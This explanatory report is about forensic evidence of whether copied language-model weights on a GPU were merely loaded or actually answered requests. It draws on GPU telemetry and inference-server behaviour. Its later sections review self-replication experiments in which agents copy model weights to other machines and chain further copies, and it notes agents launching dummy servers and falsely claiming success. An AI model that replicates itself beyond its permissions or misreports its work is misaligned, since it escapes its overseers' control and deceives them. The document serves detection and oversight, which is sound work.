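# Telling model weights that were only loaded from a model that answered requests

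## How a language model gets from files on disk to an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues or responds to text. What it writes depends almost entirely on its weights, a list of billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and stores in ordinary files. Anyone with a copy of those files, a suitable computer and some free software can run the model. An AI agent, which is a language model with tools for running commands on a computer, can do so too.

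Researchers have begun to test whether agents can do this with their own weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked agents to break into a second machine, copy a model onto it and start the model there. Some of the copies then did the same to a third machine. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic thinks small models may be only months from spreading this way through household devices such as smart ovens.

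Suppose an agent has copied its weights to another machine, and an investigator finds them in the memory of a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which most language models run). Their presence doesn't show that the copy answered any requests, because weights can stay in GPU memory for weeks without anyone sending the model a request. The difference matters because a copy that answered requests may have written code, used passwords or made further copies, while one that never ran has taken no actions of its own.

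People who test for self-replication keep these stages apart. Air and colleagues scored copying the weights, launching the server program and getting a response from the copy as separate milestones, and counted a run as a successful replication only if the copy responded. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise treats obtaining weights as one of several capabilities in its RepliBench tests. Experimenters can send the copy a question and see whether it answers, but an investigator who arrives afterwards has to work from traces. To interpret them, the investigator needs to know what the hardware does to get from a file on disk to text on a screen.

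### The files

The example throughout is Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2024. According to its model card, it has 7.61 billion parameters (another word for weights) in 28 layers. In 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so together they take about 15 GB. Qwen's copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, splits the weights into four files of a little under 4 GB each. The other files are much smaller: a configuration file of less than a kilobyte that describes the model's structure, an index of which weights are in which file, and a few megabytes of tokenizer files.

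The model works on numbers, so the tokenizer converts text into them. It splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It also converts the numbers the model outputs back into text.

A weight is a number that the model multiplies by another number as it turns input into output. It takes billions of weights together to make one continuation of a text more likely than another. Answering prompts does not change the weights, so the weight files of a copy that has answered a million prompts are byte-for-byte identical to those of a copy that has never run. Comparing the files can therefore show which model it is, but not whether it ran.

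### From disk to GPU memory

A server with a GPU has two separate working memories. The CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, uses main memory. GPU memory sits beside the GPU's processors, which can read it many times faster than they can read main memory. The weights normally have to be in GPU memory for the model to run at a useful speed.

The PCIe link, the standard connection between a computer and its add-on cards, connects the server's main memory to the GPU. It is slow compared with GPU memory. In an ordinary server, the weights can reach the GPU only through this link, which is why measuring PCIe traffic can be informative.

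The weights first move from disk to main memory. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) analyses the start-up of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. By default, vLLM memory-maps the weight files, which means it treats them as if they were already in main memory, and the operating system fetches the contents as vLLM asks for them. If another program has read the same files recently, the operating system may still have them in main memory, and loading them then requires no disk reads. A lack of disk activity is therefore poor evidence that nobody loaded a model. Kabakibo and colleagues deliberately took most of their measurements with the files already in main memory.

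Before the program can allocate memory or compute on the GPU, it has to set up state there called a CUDA context. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for general computing on its GPUs. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) studied how much power GPUs draw while they hold a model without using it. Any call to the CUDA runtime creates a context, and on all three GPU types in the study the processor clock then jumped from its resting speed to its maximum and stayed there, even though the GPU had no work to do. When Vadari deleted the model from the GPU but left the program running, the context remained and power hardly changed. A high clock speed on an idle GPU is therefore evidence that a program has created a context, but it doesn't show whether a model is loaded.

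Once the context is in place, the program copies the weights to GPU memory over the PCIe link. This is called the host-to-device transfer, where the host is the computer and the device is the GPU. The weights are then resident, meaning that they are in GPU memory, whether or not anything is computing with them.

The order of these steps varies. vLLM sets up its GPU context while starting its worker process, before it touches the weights. Vadari's trace of Qwen2.5-7B loading on an H100, a data-center GPU, suggests that the context was set up late in that case. The GPU drew no more than its resting power for most of the loading time, while the CPU unpacked the files, and its power draw then rose briefly as the weights were transferred. Loaders differ as well. Kabakibo and colleagues also tried one that reads from disk and transfers to the GPU at the same time, and another that skips main memory.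 In all of these cases, the full set of weights has to reach the GPU once.

### Starting the server

Weights loaded into memory produce no output until a program runs the model on some input. For a model that is to answer requests, this program is usually an inference server, such as vLLM, which loads the model, waits for requests, runs the model on them and sends back the output. The requests may come over a network or from another program on the same machine.

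For every request, such a server runs a forward pass, which takes the input through all the model's layers once. In each layer, the GPU reads that layer's weights and the previous layer's output, multiplies and adds, and writes the results back to its memory. *All About Transformer Inference* describes this cycle similarly. Qwen2.5-7B repeats the cycle 28 times per pass. The pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Slides by Bhatele for a University of Maryland course summarize the whole process as a prompt leading to these probabilities and then to output tokens.

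vLLM runs the model's first forward pass during start-up, before the server reports that it is ready and before any request arrives. Kabakibo and colleagues identify six start-up steps. The program sets up its environment, reads in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and loads the weights. It then compiles the model's operations into faster GPU code, runs the model on dummy input to find out how much memory a pass needs, and runs it on dummy input again to record the sequence of GPU operations so that it can replay them quickly later. At the end of these steps, the tokenizer has not yet translated any user's text.

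Signs of computation alone do not prove that a model answered requests, because start-up passes also run computation during loading.

### A prompt arrives

Qwen's page for the model gives an example of using it with vLLM. One command starts the server, and a separate command sends it a question about the capital of France. If someone ran only the first command, the machine would have the weights in GPU memory, a live context, a history of start-up computation and an open port, but it would not have answered any requests.

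When the second command comes, the server's CPU side receives the text, uses the tokenizer to turn it into token numbers, and sends those few numbers to the GPU. The remaining work has two rather different phases.

In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. The GPU uses each weight it fetches from memory for the entire prompt, so it does a lot of computation per byte read, and computing speed limits how fast prefill runs. Each layer also computes two sets of numbers for each token, its key and its value, which the model uses later to look back at that token. The GPU stores these in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute them for the whole text each time it added a token.

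During start-up, vLLM measures how much GPU memory is left and reserves it for the KV cache, so memory use need not jump when a prompt arrives. A nearly full GPU may therefore hold the cache of a model that is answering requests, or only an empty reservation.

Prefill ends with the first token of the answer, and decode produces the rest one at a time. At each step, the model runs the token it has just produced through all its layers, using the KV cache for the earlier tokens, then adds the new key and value to the cache and picks the next token. An answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred forward passes. Each pass handles only one new token, so it does little arithmetic per weight, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested models including Qwen2.5-7B in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* and found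 that the processors were busier during prefill and the GPU's memory was busier during decode.

How a request's time divides between prefill and decode depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Wang and colleagues found that prefill took a growing share of the time as they lengthened the prompt and kept the answer the same length. A request to read a long document and reply yes or no is nearly all prefill, so not every answered request will include a long stretch of decode.

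Decode stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The tokenizer turns the output back into text, and the server returns it, often piece by piece while the model is still generating the rest. The weights then stay in GPU memory, unchanged, while the server waits for the next request.

### One transfer, many reads

Loading copies the weights across the PCIe link once. Each decode step then reads them from GPU memory, with very little PCIe traffic. The investigator can use GPU readings to tell whether a model answered requests or was only loaded mostly because of this difference.

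The GPU rereads the weights for every token because the storage inside its processors is far too small to hold all 15 GB. The processors fetch a portion from GPU memory, use it and discard it to make room for the next. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the weights fetched for a token are used once before the next step. The GPU also has to reread the whole KV cache at every step. Very little has to cross the PCIe link meanwhile, only the CPU's instructions to the GPU and the number of the chosen token on the way back.

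*BOOST* (2026), a paper on speeding up decode, describes this phase as reloading the weights at every iteration. These reloads copy weights from GPU memory to the processors over connections inside the GPU, without reading the files again. Someone who searched disk or PCIe records for the reloads would find none and might wrongly conclude that the model never ran.

Decode doesn't necessarily use all of a GPU's memory bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed the decode steps of Qwen2.5-7B and two similar models on four types of GPU, with a single request at a time. On the slowest GPU, steps took not much longer than reading the weights and the cache from memory, as the usual account predicts. The fastest GPU used only a modest part of its memory bandwidth, and Chen traced a measurable part of the delay to the CPU, which has to launch each small GPU operation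 in turn. The reads therefore recur at every step, but on a fast GPU with one user there can be considerable gaps between them.

The contrast has exceptions. If a model is too big for GPU memory, the operator can leave part of it in main memory, and then weights do cross the link during decode. *BOOST* proposes reading from both memories at the same time for speed. NVIDIA's GH200 joins a CPU and a GPU that can share memory, so the usual description of two memories joined by one slow link doesn't fit it well. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, read only part of their weights per token. A server that handles several requests together can read the weights once for all of them, so the number of reads is a poor measure of the number of answers. None of these exceptions affects the simple case of Qwen2.5-7B alone on a GPU with room for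 it.

The dummy passes at start-up matter more because they occur in that simple case. They also read the weights from GPU memory without a new transfer, so such reads are evidence that the model computed something but don't establish that it answered a request.

### What an investigator can look at

Telemetry from the machine may be available. It consists of measurements that the hardware and its software take automatically while the machine runs, such as how much memory programs have allocated, how much power the GPU draws and how busy its parts are. These measurements are indirect evidence, because nobody can watch weights move through a chip.

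The first of the two main sources for NVIDIA GPUs is NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists utilization, memory, temperature, power, clock speeds and running processes among the data a program can read through it. Most people use NVML through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that prints the current state of each GPU.

The second is DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, which NVIDIA offers to cluster operators. It runs on each machine, supports continuous monitoring and can link its readings to a process or scheduled job. Vadari used DCGM for the production machines and nvidia-smi for the controlled experiments.

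Running nvidia-smi shows what is on the GPU at that moment. An investigator can look up whether the GPU was decoding last Tuesday only if a monitoring system was collecting measurements then and kept them. Even a complete set of measurements would not contain the prompt or the reply.

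## What counts as loaded, run and queried

People describe copied models as running, live or deployed, but these words can cover different situations. Anthropic's warning about household devices rests on tests described in Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), which says that a small model "got inference running" on eight of nine types of hardware. A Tom's Hardware article on the same tests, *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, says that the model could establish an inference server on those eight types. Both descriptions could be literally true of a model that never answered a question, because inference also runs during a start-up pass and an inference server may never receive a request. To say anything definite about a copy, an investigator needs narrower terms, each tied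 to a checkable fact.

### Six states

| State | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| Files present | A complete set of the model's weight files is on storage that the machine can read. |
| Weights resident | All the weights are in GPU memory. |
| Forward pass executed | At least one input, real or dummy, has gone through all the model's layers. |
| Server ready | A program is accepting requests and would pass them to the loaded model. |
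| Request answered | An input from outside the start-up routine has reached the model, and the model has returned an output for it. |
| Answer used | A person or program has acted on the content of that output. |

"Loaded" means the weights are in memory, "run" means the model has completed at least one forward pass, and "queried" means it has answered at least one request from outside. A model can be loaded without having been run, or run without having been queried.

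Weight files often sit on a disk without anyone loading them. When Air and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as the copying agent, it got a set of weights onto the second machine in 20 runs and did not launch a server in any of them. The files also don't show where they came from. In some of the study's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, which leaves the same files on disk as an ordinary download by the machine's owner.

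Weights can be resident before the model has computed anything. Every vLLM server is briefly in this state while it compiles the model's operations, and a script that loads a model and then waits can stay in it indefinitely. If a model is split across several devices, its weights are resident only when every part is loaded. Anthropic's researchers spread a single model over 15 Android TV boxes, according to Tom's Hardware, so examining one box would reveal only a fraction of the model. If a device runs the model on its CPU, the weights are resident when they are in main memory rather than GPU memory.

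A model can run a forward pass without the server ever becoming ready. For example, vLLM's start-up can fail if its first dummy pass shows too little memory left for the KV cache. The model has then run, but no request could have reached it. A server can also be ready without having received any requests. In Qwen's example, this is the case if someone runs the first of the two commands but not the second.

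An answer can also go unused, for example when an agent that has just set up a copy sends it a test question and checks only that something comes back. By contrast, in the longest chain that Air and colleagues ran, across four rented machines on three continents, the copies on the second and third machines each wrote commands that an agent program carried out to set up the next copy. If records show that the copy on one machine produced the copy on another in this way, the earlier copy must have answered requests, whatever the GPU readings are.

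Some of these states can end. The weights leave GPU memory when the server stops, and someone can delete the files. If they do so while the server is running, the model keeps answering from the weights already in memory. Forward passes and answered requests are events, so they still happened even if no trace of them remains. A GPU that is empty today may have held a copy that answered thousands of requests last week. A claim about a copy therefore needs a time, as in "the weights were resident at noon on Tuesday" rather than "the model was loaded".

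### Hard cases

A copy of a model counts as "queried" if an input reached it, the input came from outside the start-up routine, and the copy returned an output. Most disputes about a particular copy are about one of these three conditions.

A copy that has completed only start-up passes has run but does not count as queried, because the server makes up the dummy input itself. Nobody wants the output. The GPU does the same kind of arithmetic as it does for a real request, but a start-up pass carries no instruction from anyone and gives nobody an answer to act on, so an investigator can't learn from it what the copy did for anyone.

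A copy does not count as queried when the server answers a request without passing anything to the model. For example, a monitoring program may check every minute whether the server is up, and the server's CPU side replies that it is. The server may also reject a request before the model receives it, because the request is too long or lacks a password. In both cases, a network record can show a message in and a message out even though the model processed nothing.

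A reply may even come from a machine with no working model. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) told agents built on two open models to replicate themselves. In three of its ten trials, the agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did not know how. It sometimes failed to realize that it had to start a language model, and either kept trying to work out why the copy did not respond or started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's model. Someone looking at a list of processes on that machine might well have mistaken the dummy server for a working copy.

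A one-token test request from the agent that made the copy counts as a query, because the input came from outside the server, went through the model's layers and produced an output. The sender can be a program, even the agent under suspicion, and the answer can be any length. Length does affect the traces, because a one-token answer ends with prefill.

A copy counts as queried even if it has produced only a single test token. A test request shows that the whole chain from text to weights to text worked, which is more than a ready server shows, but it doesn't show that the copy did anything else. Because "the copy was queried" can sound more alarming than that, "answer used" is a separate state. Test requests are also common. In a typical successful run in the Palisade study, as Air and colleagues describe it, the agent installs vLLM, starts it and checks that the model responds to test queries,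 so a copy made this way has usually answered something before any human learns that it exists.

A copy that only scores prompts also counts as queried, though this case is less obvious. In scoring, someone sends a text and asks only for the probability the model assigns to it, or which of two endings the model rates as more likely. The model processes the text in one forward pass and returns numbers without writing new text. This meets the definition above because an outside input reached the model and the model's output went back to the sender. Scoring can be quite useful. For example, a program could sort thousands of emails by comparing the probabilities of "important" and "unimportant" after each one. An investigator who took "queried" to mean "generated text" would not count this work, and would fail to detect it in the readings if they looked only for decode.

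Offline batch generation skips the "server ready" state. A program loads the model, reads a thousand prompts from a file, writes a thousand answers to another file and exits, without opening a port or receiving a request over the network. The copy still counts as queried a thousand times, because the prompts came from a file that somebody supplied rather than from the program's start-up routine. Although a model usually reaches "server ready" before it answers, it doesn't have to, so an absence of network traffic can't rule out use.

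The boundary is partly a convention. If an operator's launch script sends the word "hello" to every new server to warm it up, that request counts because it comes from outside the server. vLLM's dummy passes don't count, although they serve much the same purpose. Any rule will separate some near-identical cases, but this one at least separates cases that leave different records, because a warm-up request, unlike a dummy pass, takes the same path through the server as a user's question.

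### Where replication experiments draw the line

Published tests of self-replication stop at different places among these states, and their success rates are not comparable unless the reader knows where.

The loosest criterion is in *SOCK*, a benchmark by Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025). It defines self-replication as creating a functioning, running copy, but its five tasks require less. In the easiest, the agent has to duplicate its own code or program file in the current folder. In another, it has to start a new process, which may be a copy of itself or just a harmless command. The hardest kind of replication in the suite is copying code to a neighbouring container (an isolated environment that works much like a separate machine) and reporting where it is. No task involves querying the copy. By default the containers have about 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space, so even the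 15 GB of Qwen2.5-7B would not fit. Raizada and colleagues report that models completed 26 of 40 attempts, but this figure measures the handling of program files and processes, not whether a language model was loaded.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted starting a new instance as replication. Their agents managed a service on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. In the load-balancing test, an agent achieved replication when it issued a command to add copies of its service and the command began creating at least one. The new copy did not have to answer any requests. A later milestone required the agent to confirm from the service's load reading that an overload had ended. If the load fell because new copies were taking some of the traffic, they must have been answering requests. But that is an inference from a reading for the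 whole service, which can't show which copy answered which requests.

Air and colleagues come closest to measuring the step that matters here, because they record launching vLLM ("started serving") separately from getting an answer from the copy ("model responding"). The table shows how many runs reached each milestone. Qwen3.5-122B has three sets of runs, one for each hop. In hop 1, the original agent does the copying. In hops 2 and 3, the runs start from a machine that an agent set up in an earlier hop.

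| Agent | Weights on second machine | vLLM launched | Copy responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, hop 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, hop 2 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, hop 3 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
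| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 12 | 12 |

In total, 224 runs got the weights onto the second machine, 132 launched a server and 94 got an answer. These totals depend on how many times the experimenters ran each model, so they don't estimate how often copies work in general. They do show that weight files, or a command that launched vLLM, would have been poor evidence that a copy ever answered.

The agents failed at different stages. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B often failed to launch vLLM, but whenever they launched it, the copy responded. Claude Opus 4.5 launched it in most runs but got an answer in only 6 of 26. Opus 4.6 got one in 29 of 34, a difference much too large to be chance. An investigator who finds a launched server therefore can't use a single success rate to estimate how likely it is to have answered requests, even among agents from the same company.

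The decline over the three hops of Qwen3.5-122B, from 9 of 9 to 10 of 14 to 6 of 12, is harder to interpret. The samples are small, so 6 of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The milestone also changes for chain runs, where the study's list includes launching the next agent under "model responding". The count might therefore leave out a copy that answered a test question but never launched another agent, although elsewhere the study treats a run as successful whether or not the chain continues.

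Some of the 38 runs with a launched server and no response may never have loaded the model's weights. Launching vLLM only starts a program, which can fail long before the weights are in GPU memory, for example because a library is missing, a file path is wrong or the GPU has too little memory. Other runs may have finished loading the weights after the agent stopped. Air and colleagues attribute most late failures to transfers that timed out or to agents that ran out of room in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account. An agent that ran out of room while vLLM was still loading could have left behind a server that became ready a few minutes later and received no requests. Telling these runs apart would require checking each machine's GPU memory and server state.

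In the rows for Claude and GPT, the agents installed Qwen3.5-122B because they run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights. Anthropic's network test also involved a substitute model. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 set up servers on all eight emulated devices in four of five trials, but it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B while GLM-5.2 itself ran elsewhere. A response from such a server shows that some model answered, but establishing whether that model was a copy of the agent requires comparing the weight files.

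Pan and colleagues required a copy of the agent itself. In their 2024 experiments, a trial succeeded if it produced a new, separate system that had the same functionality as the original and was still running afterwards. They expected two programs to be running: a server for the language model and an agent program that took tasks and sent questions to the model. By this standard, the agent built on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and the one built on Llama 3.1 70B in five.

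Requiring two programs closes a loophole. The task in 2024 was to make a copy on the same device where the original's language model was running. A copied agent program that was still connected to that model could have answered questions without anyone loading a second set of weights. Pan and colleagues excluded models available only over the internet for a related reason, since a copied agent program would still depend on the company's server and would stop working if the company switched the server off.

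The follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), moved the copy to a separate container with its own GPU and added a manual check. Both programs had to be running there, and a tester sent the agent program a greeting to see whether it responded. Eleven of 32 systems passed at least once in ten trials. In this report's terms, the greeting tests for "request answered". It is a weak test of "same functionality" because the original had seven GPUs and the copy had one, so a copy could conceivably return a greeting and still run out of memory on a long task.

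The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, also from 2025, has a stricter test. In its Recursive Replication task, an agent has to serve a set of weights and run an agent script on other machines. To pass, the copy must then do the same task itself. A copy that passes has answered requests, and its answers have been used for something difficult. RepliBench results are good evidence about what agents can do, but because the criterion is so strict, a failed run doesn't show that the copy was never queried. A copy that answers a hundred questions and then makes a mistake while setting up its own successor fails the task, just like a copy that never starts.

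The AI Security Institute also found that models sometimes claimed to have completed a task without taking any action. An agent's statement that its copy is running and responding is therefore weak evidence for any of the six states, and an investigator would want to see the server's logs before believing it.

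## What GPU readings measure and how often they are taken

No GPU reading measures whether a model has answered a request, so an investigator has to infer from the readings which of the six states a copy of the model has reached. Several readings have misleading names, and several rise even when a program is only copying data into GPU memory, so a model that is only loading can look like one that is running.

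### Memory used

Memory used is the amount of GPU memory that programs and the driver have claimed. It rises when a program allocates memory, before any data is copied there, and stays the same while the program reads or writes data, so a nearly full GPU is not necessarily busy. A reading of 15 GB could be Qwen2.5-7B's weights, another program's data, or memory that a program has allocated but not yet filled, such as vLLM's KV cache before the first request.

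The memory reading can also stay high after a program ends if the operating system manages GPU memory instead of NVIDIA's driver. In that case, the operating system typically keeps the memory allocated, according to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi. On ordinary machines, the driver may reserve a little memory even when the GPU has no work, so the reading won't necessarily be zero.

### GPU utilization and memory utilization

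GPU utilization is the percentage of a sample period in which at least one kernel was executing. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a forward pass consists of many kernels. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the GPU.

The reading doesn't measure how much of the chip a kernel uses. An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of processors that do the GPU's computing. According to an answer in *GPU utilization*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a single thread on one SM can make the GPU count as fully active. A small kernel running continuously on one SM, less than 1% of an A100, could therefore produce a reading of 100%.

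Copying data to a GPU seems to count as utilization, even though NVIDIA's definition mentions only kernels. In another forum thread, *Why torch.Tensor.cuda() utilizes GPU?*, a user moved data to a GPU and saw nvidia-smi report activity only during the move. The person who replied confirmed that nvidia-smi shows utilization during a host-to-device transfer and combines copies and kernels in one percentage. This is only one user's test and one reply, but an investigator would be wise to assume that loading weights raises GPU utilization even if the model never runs.

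The reading has other sources of error. According to the same thread, running nvidia-smi can produce a non-zero value. NVIDIA also notes that utilization can look high while the driver starts, because the driver is cleaning the GPU's error-correcting memory. On Linux, the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless an administrator has turned on a setting called persistence mode. An investigator who runs nvidia-smi on an unused machine could therefore start the driver and cause the activity it reports. In *Why the utilization from kernel activity records is not equal to GPU*, a user with two programs sharing the GPU got 90% utilization from NVML but 50% from a log of kernel execution.

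NVML also reports memory utilization, which is the percentage of the sample period during which the GPU was reading or writing its memory. It doesn't measure how full the memory is, so a GPU with 95% of its memory allocated and no work to do has a memory utilization near zero. By this definition, loading weights raises the reading because it writes to GPU memory. Decode raises it too, so the reading doesn't distinguish between them.

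### Power and clock speeds

nvidia-smi reports the power draw of the whole board in watts. Most recent GPUs offer both an average over the last second and an "instantaneous" value. Extra power shows that the GPU is doing something, but training, a game and a language model can all draw the same number of watts. A plain copy raises power as well, at least briefly, as Vadari's trace of a loading model showed.

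On the NVIDIA A100, nvidia-smi's power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages power over only 25 of them, so power drawn during the other 75 does not affect it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) report this in *Part-time Power Measurements*, which tested over 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switched between high and low power in a regular pattern. Where they had physical access to the card, they also put a power meter between it and its power supply. In one demonstration, nvidia-smi gave values from 80 to 200 watts for the same kernel.

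How much this matters depends on the GPU and the option. The H100's instantaneous value has the same gap, but recent drivers report the one-second average by default. The A100 has no one-second average. The older Volta and Pascal generations measure for 10 of every 20 milliseconds.

When a model generates text for several seconds, many of the 25-millisecond windows fall while it is working, so the gaps between them hardly matter. But a burst shorter than 75 milliseconds can fall entirely between two windows, and a one-token answer to a short prompt could be that brief. The one-second average has no such gaps, but short bursts raise it only slightly. If a GPU draws an extra 200 watts for a tenth of a second, the average rises by at most 20 watts.

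NVIDIA documented the sensor as accurate to within 5 watts. Yang and colleagues found that the error is instead proportional to the power drawn, usually within 5%, which could be 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. The percentage differs between cards, even of the same model, but is nearly constant for any one card. Comparing the same GPU's power on different days is therefore fairly safe, but a difference of a few watts from a published figure for another card means very little.

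Clock speeds, in megahertz, show how fast the processors and the memory are running. Copying weights to a GPU requires a CUDA context, and in Vadari's tests the context alone raised the processor clock to its maximum. Clocks can also stay high after work ends. A reply in *GPU power consumption doesn't follow GPU usage* describes this delay but says NVIDIA hasn't published the rules behind it. An administrator can also lock the clock at a chosen speed. A low clock is more useful evidence than a high one because, on the GPU types in Vadari's study, a clock at its resting speed suggests that no program had a context, and so that no CUDA program was holding weights on the GPU.

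### PCIe traffic

The PCIe readings give the rate of traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer. "Receive" and "transmit" are relative to the GPU, so loading weights appears under receive. A plain copy from main memory raises the receive reading by definition, which makes it the best of the momentary readings for detecting a load. It does not reliably show whether the model then ran, because decode sends so little data over the link.

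nvidia-smi's PCIe value covers only the past 20 milliseconds. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, give an example of what that can miss. They took a reading every 90 seconds while a program ran for about 46 seconds between two of them. nvidia-smi's ordinary readings showed nothing received and almost nothing sent. Counter-based readings, which cover the whole interval, showed traffic in both directions. But nvidia-smi printed those one interval late, so someone who took the timestamps at face value would have dated the transfer a minute and a half too late.

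DCGM averages PCIe traffic over an interval. NVIDIA's *Profiling* guide says that 1 GB transferred within one second reads as 1 GB per second, whether the transfer was steady or came in bursts. The figure includes protocol headers, so it slightly overstates the amount of data. On machines where the CPU and GPU communicate mainly over another link, PCIe readings can miss most of the traffic between them.

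### SM, tensor-core and DRAM activity

DCGM offers three readings that are more informative than GPU utilization. Each comes from hardware counters and is a fraction between 0 and 1.

SM activity is the fraction of time that an SM had at least one group of threads assigned to it, averaged over all the SMs. It distinguishes a small kernel from one that fills the chip. A value of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the SMs were active all the time or that all of them were active a fifth of the time. Threads waiting for data count as active, so high SM activity doesn't necessarily mean much arithmetic. SM activity can exceed GPU utilization, as Wassermann and colleagues noticed, because it counts clock cycles and the clock may run more slowly when the GPU is idle.

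Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores were in use. Tensor cores multiply matrices, and matrix multiplication is most of the arithmetic in a language model. Training, image models and scientific programs use these cores too, so the reading is evidence only of matrix multiplication.

DRAM activity is the fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from GPU memory. In practice, a program can reach at most about 0.8, so a reading of 0.7 means the memory is close to its limit. DRAM activity comes closest to measuring the repeated reading of weights during decode, but it doesn't show what the GPU read or why.

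Tensor and DRAM activity don't always rise together. In a test on an A100, NVIDIA ran a program that only multiplied matrices. Tensor activity was about 0.93, but DRAM activity was 0.000 because the program barely used the GPU's main memory. A model in decode couldn't produce that pattern because it has to fetch its weights from main memory for every token.

Plain host-to-device copies use dedicated copy engines, which a reply in *Three concurrent cudaMemcpyAsync(HtoD) calls still serialized on H100/H20* describes as designed to fill the PCIe link. The SMs and tensor cores don't do the copying, so their activity should stay near zero. If SM activity rises during loading, the program may be clearing memory or moving data within the GPU, since these jobs often run as kernels on the SMs.

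A copy over PCIe should raise DRAM activity only slightly. NVIDIA lists a maximum PCIe Gen3 speed of 985 MB per second per lane, or almost 16 GB per second for a 16-lane card. The A100 in NVIDIA's test could move 1,555 GB per second to and from its own memory. A copy at the link's full speed would use about 1% of the memory's bandwidth, or 2% over a Gen4 link. High DRAM activity for several seconds therefore can't come from the transfer alone.

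A zero from DCGM doesn't always mean the GPU was idle. Some GPUs can't take certain readings at the same time, so DCGM alternates between them, and at short intervals it can return zeroes for readings it hasn't taken yet. If someone pauses DCGM's collection to use another profiling tool, DCGM returns blanks for every GPU it monitors on that machine.

### Totals that keep counting

A momentary reading covers only its own sample period, while the difference between two readings of a cumulative counter includes everything counted between them.

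The most widely available counter is total energy, which NVML reports in millijoules since the driver last loaded. Suppose a GPU draws 100 watts while it holds a model and 300 while it answers, and a monitoring system reads the counter every 30 seconds. An idle interval adds 3,000 joules, and one with a two-second answer adds 3,400. The counter includes the extra 400 joules even if the GPU was idle when power was read at the start and end of the interval. It doesn't show whether the extra energy went to an answer, a start-up pass or another program. The counter presumably relies on the same sensor as the power readings, so it may have similar errors.

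DCGM can also keep a running total of bytes received over PCIe. If this counter is on, loading Qwen2.5-7B would add at least 15 GB to the total, however short the transfer. According to *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, NVIDIA's standard monitoring add-on collects total energy by default, but not the PCIe total or SM activity.

GPM, a set of readings that NVIDIA added to NVML for the H100 and later GPUs, also works by comparing counters at two moments. The moments must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, but GPM counts all activity between them. In four weeks of once-a-minute readings from 208 H100s, Wassermann and colleagues found that GPM's version of GPU utilization had a correlation of 0.86 with power, compared with 0.79 for nvidia-smi's version.

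### Records for each process

All of these readings describe a whole GPU, which may be running several programs. nvidia-smi can also list each process on the GPU and how much memory it is using. While a program is still running, this list is usually the quickest way to find out whether the memory is held by an inference server or something else.

NVML can also attribute utilization to individual processes. Each sample holds a process ID, a time and utilization figures, according to NVIDIA's *nvmlProcessUtilizationSample_t Struct Reference* (2025). These figures are unreliable when programs share a GPU. In *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*, a user ran one process that was busy for 0.2 seconds of each second and another that was busy for 0.3. NVML assigned 50% to one and nothing to the other. A respondent said that the calculation doesn't support processes running at the same time.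 On a shared GPU, NVML could therefore attribute another program's work to an idle model server, or show a busy server as idle.

Accounting mode is the only feature here that keeps a summary of a process after it exits. NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_t* page lists the contents: the process's start time, how long its compute context was active, the most memory it ever allocated, and its average GPU and memory utilization over its lifetime. From these, an investigator could establish that a process that ended yesterday had allocated 16 GB and kept a context for six hours.

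Accounting is off by default, and switching it on requires administrator rights. NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics* documentation says that the records disappear when the driver unloads or someone turns accounting off. Records of new processes eventually overwrite older ones, and an administrator can clear the records of finished processes. Accounting isn't available on GPUs split into smaller virtual ones with NVIDIA's MIG feature.

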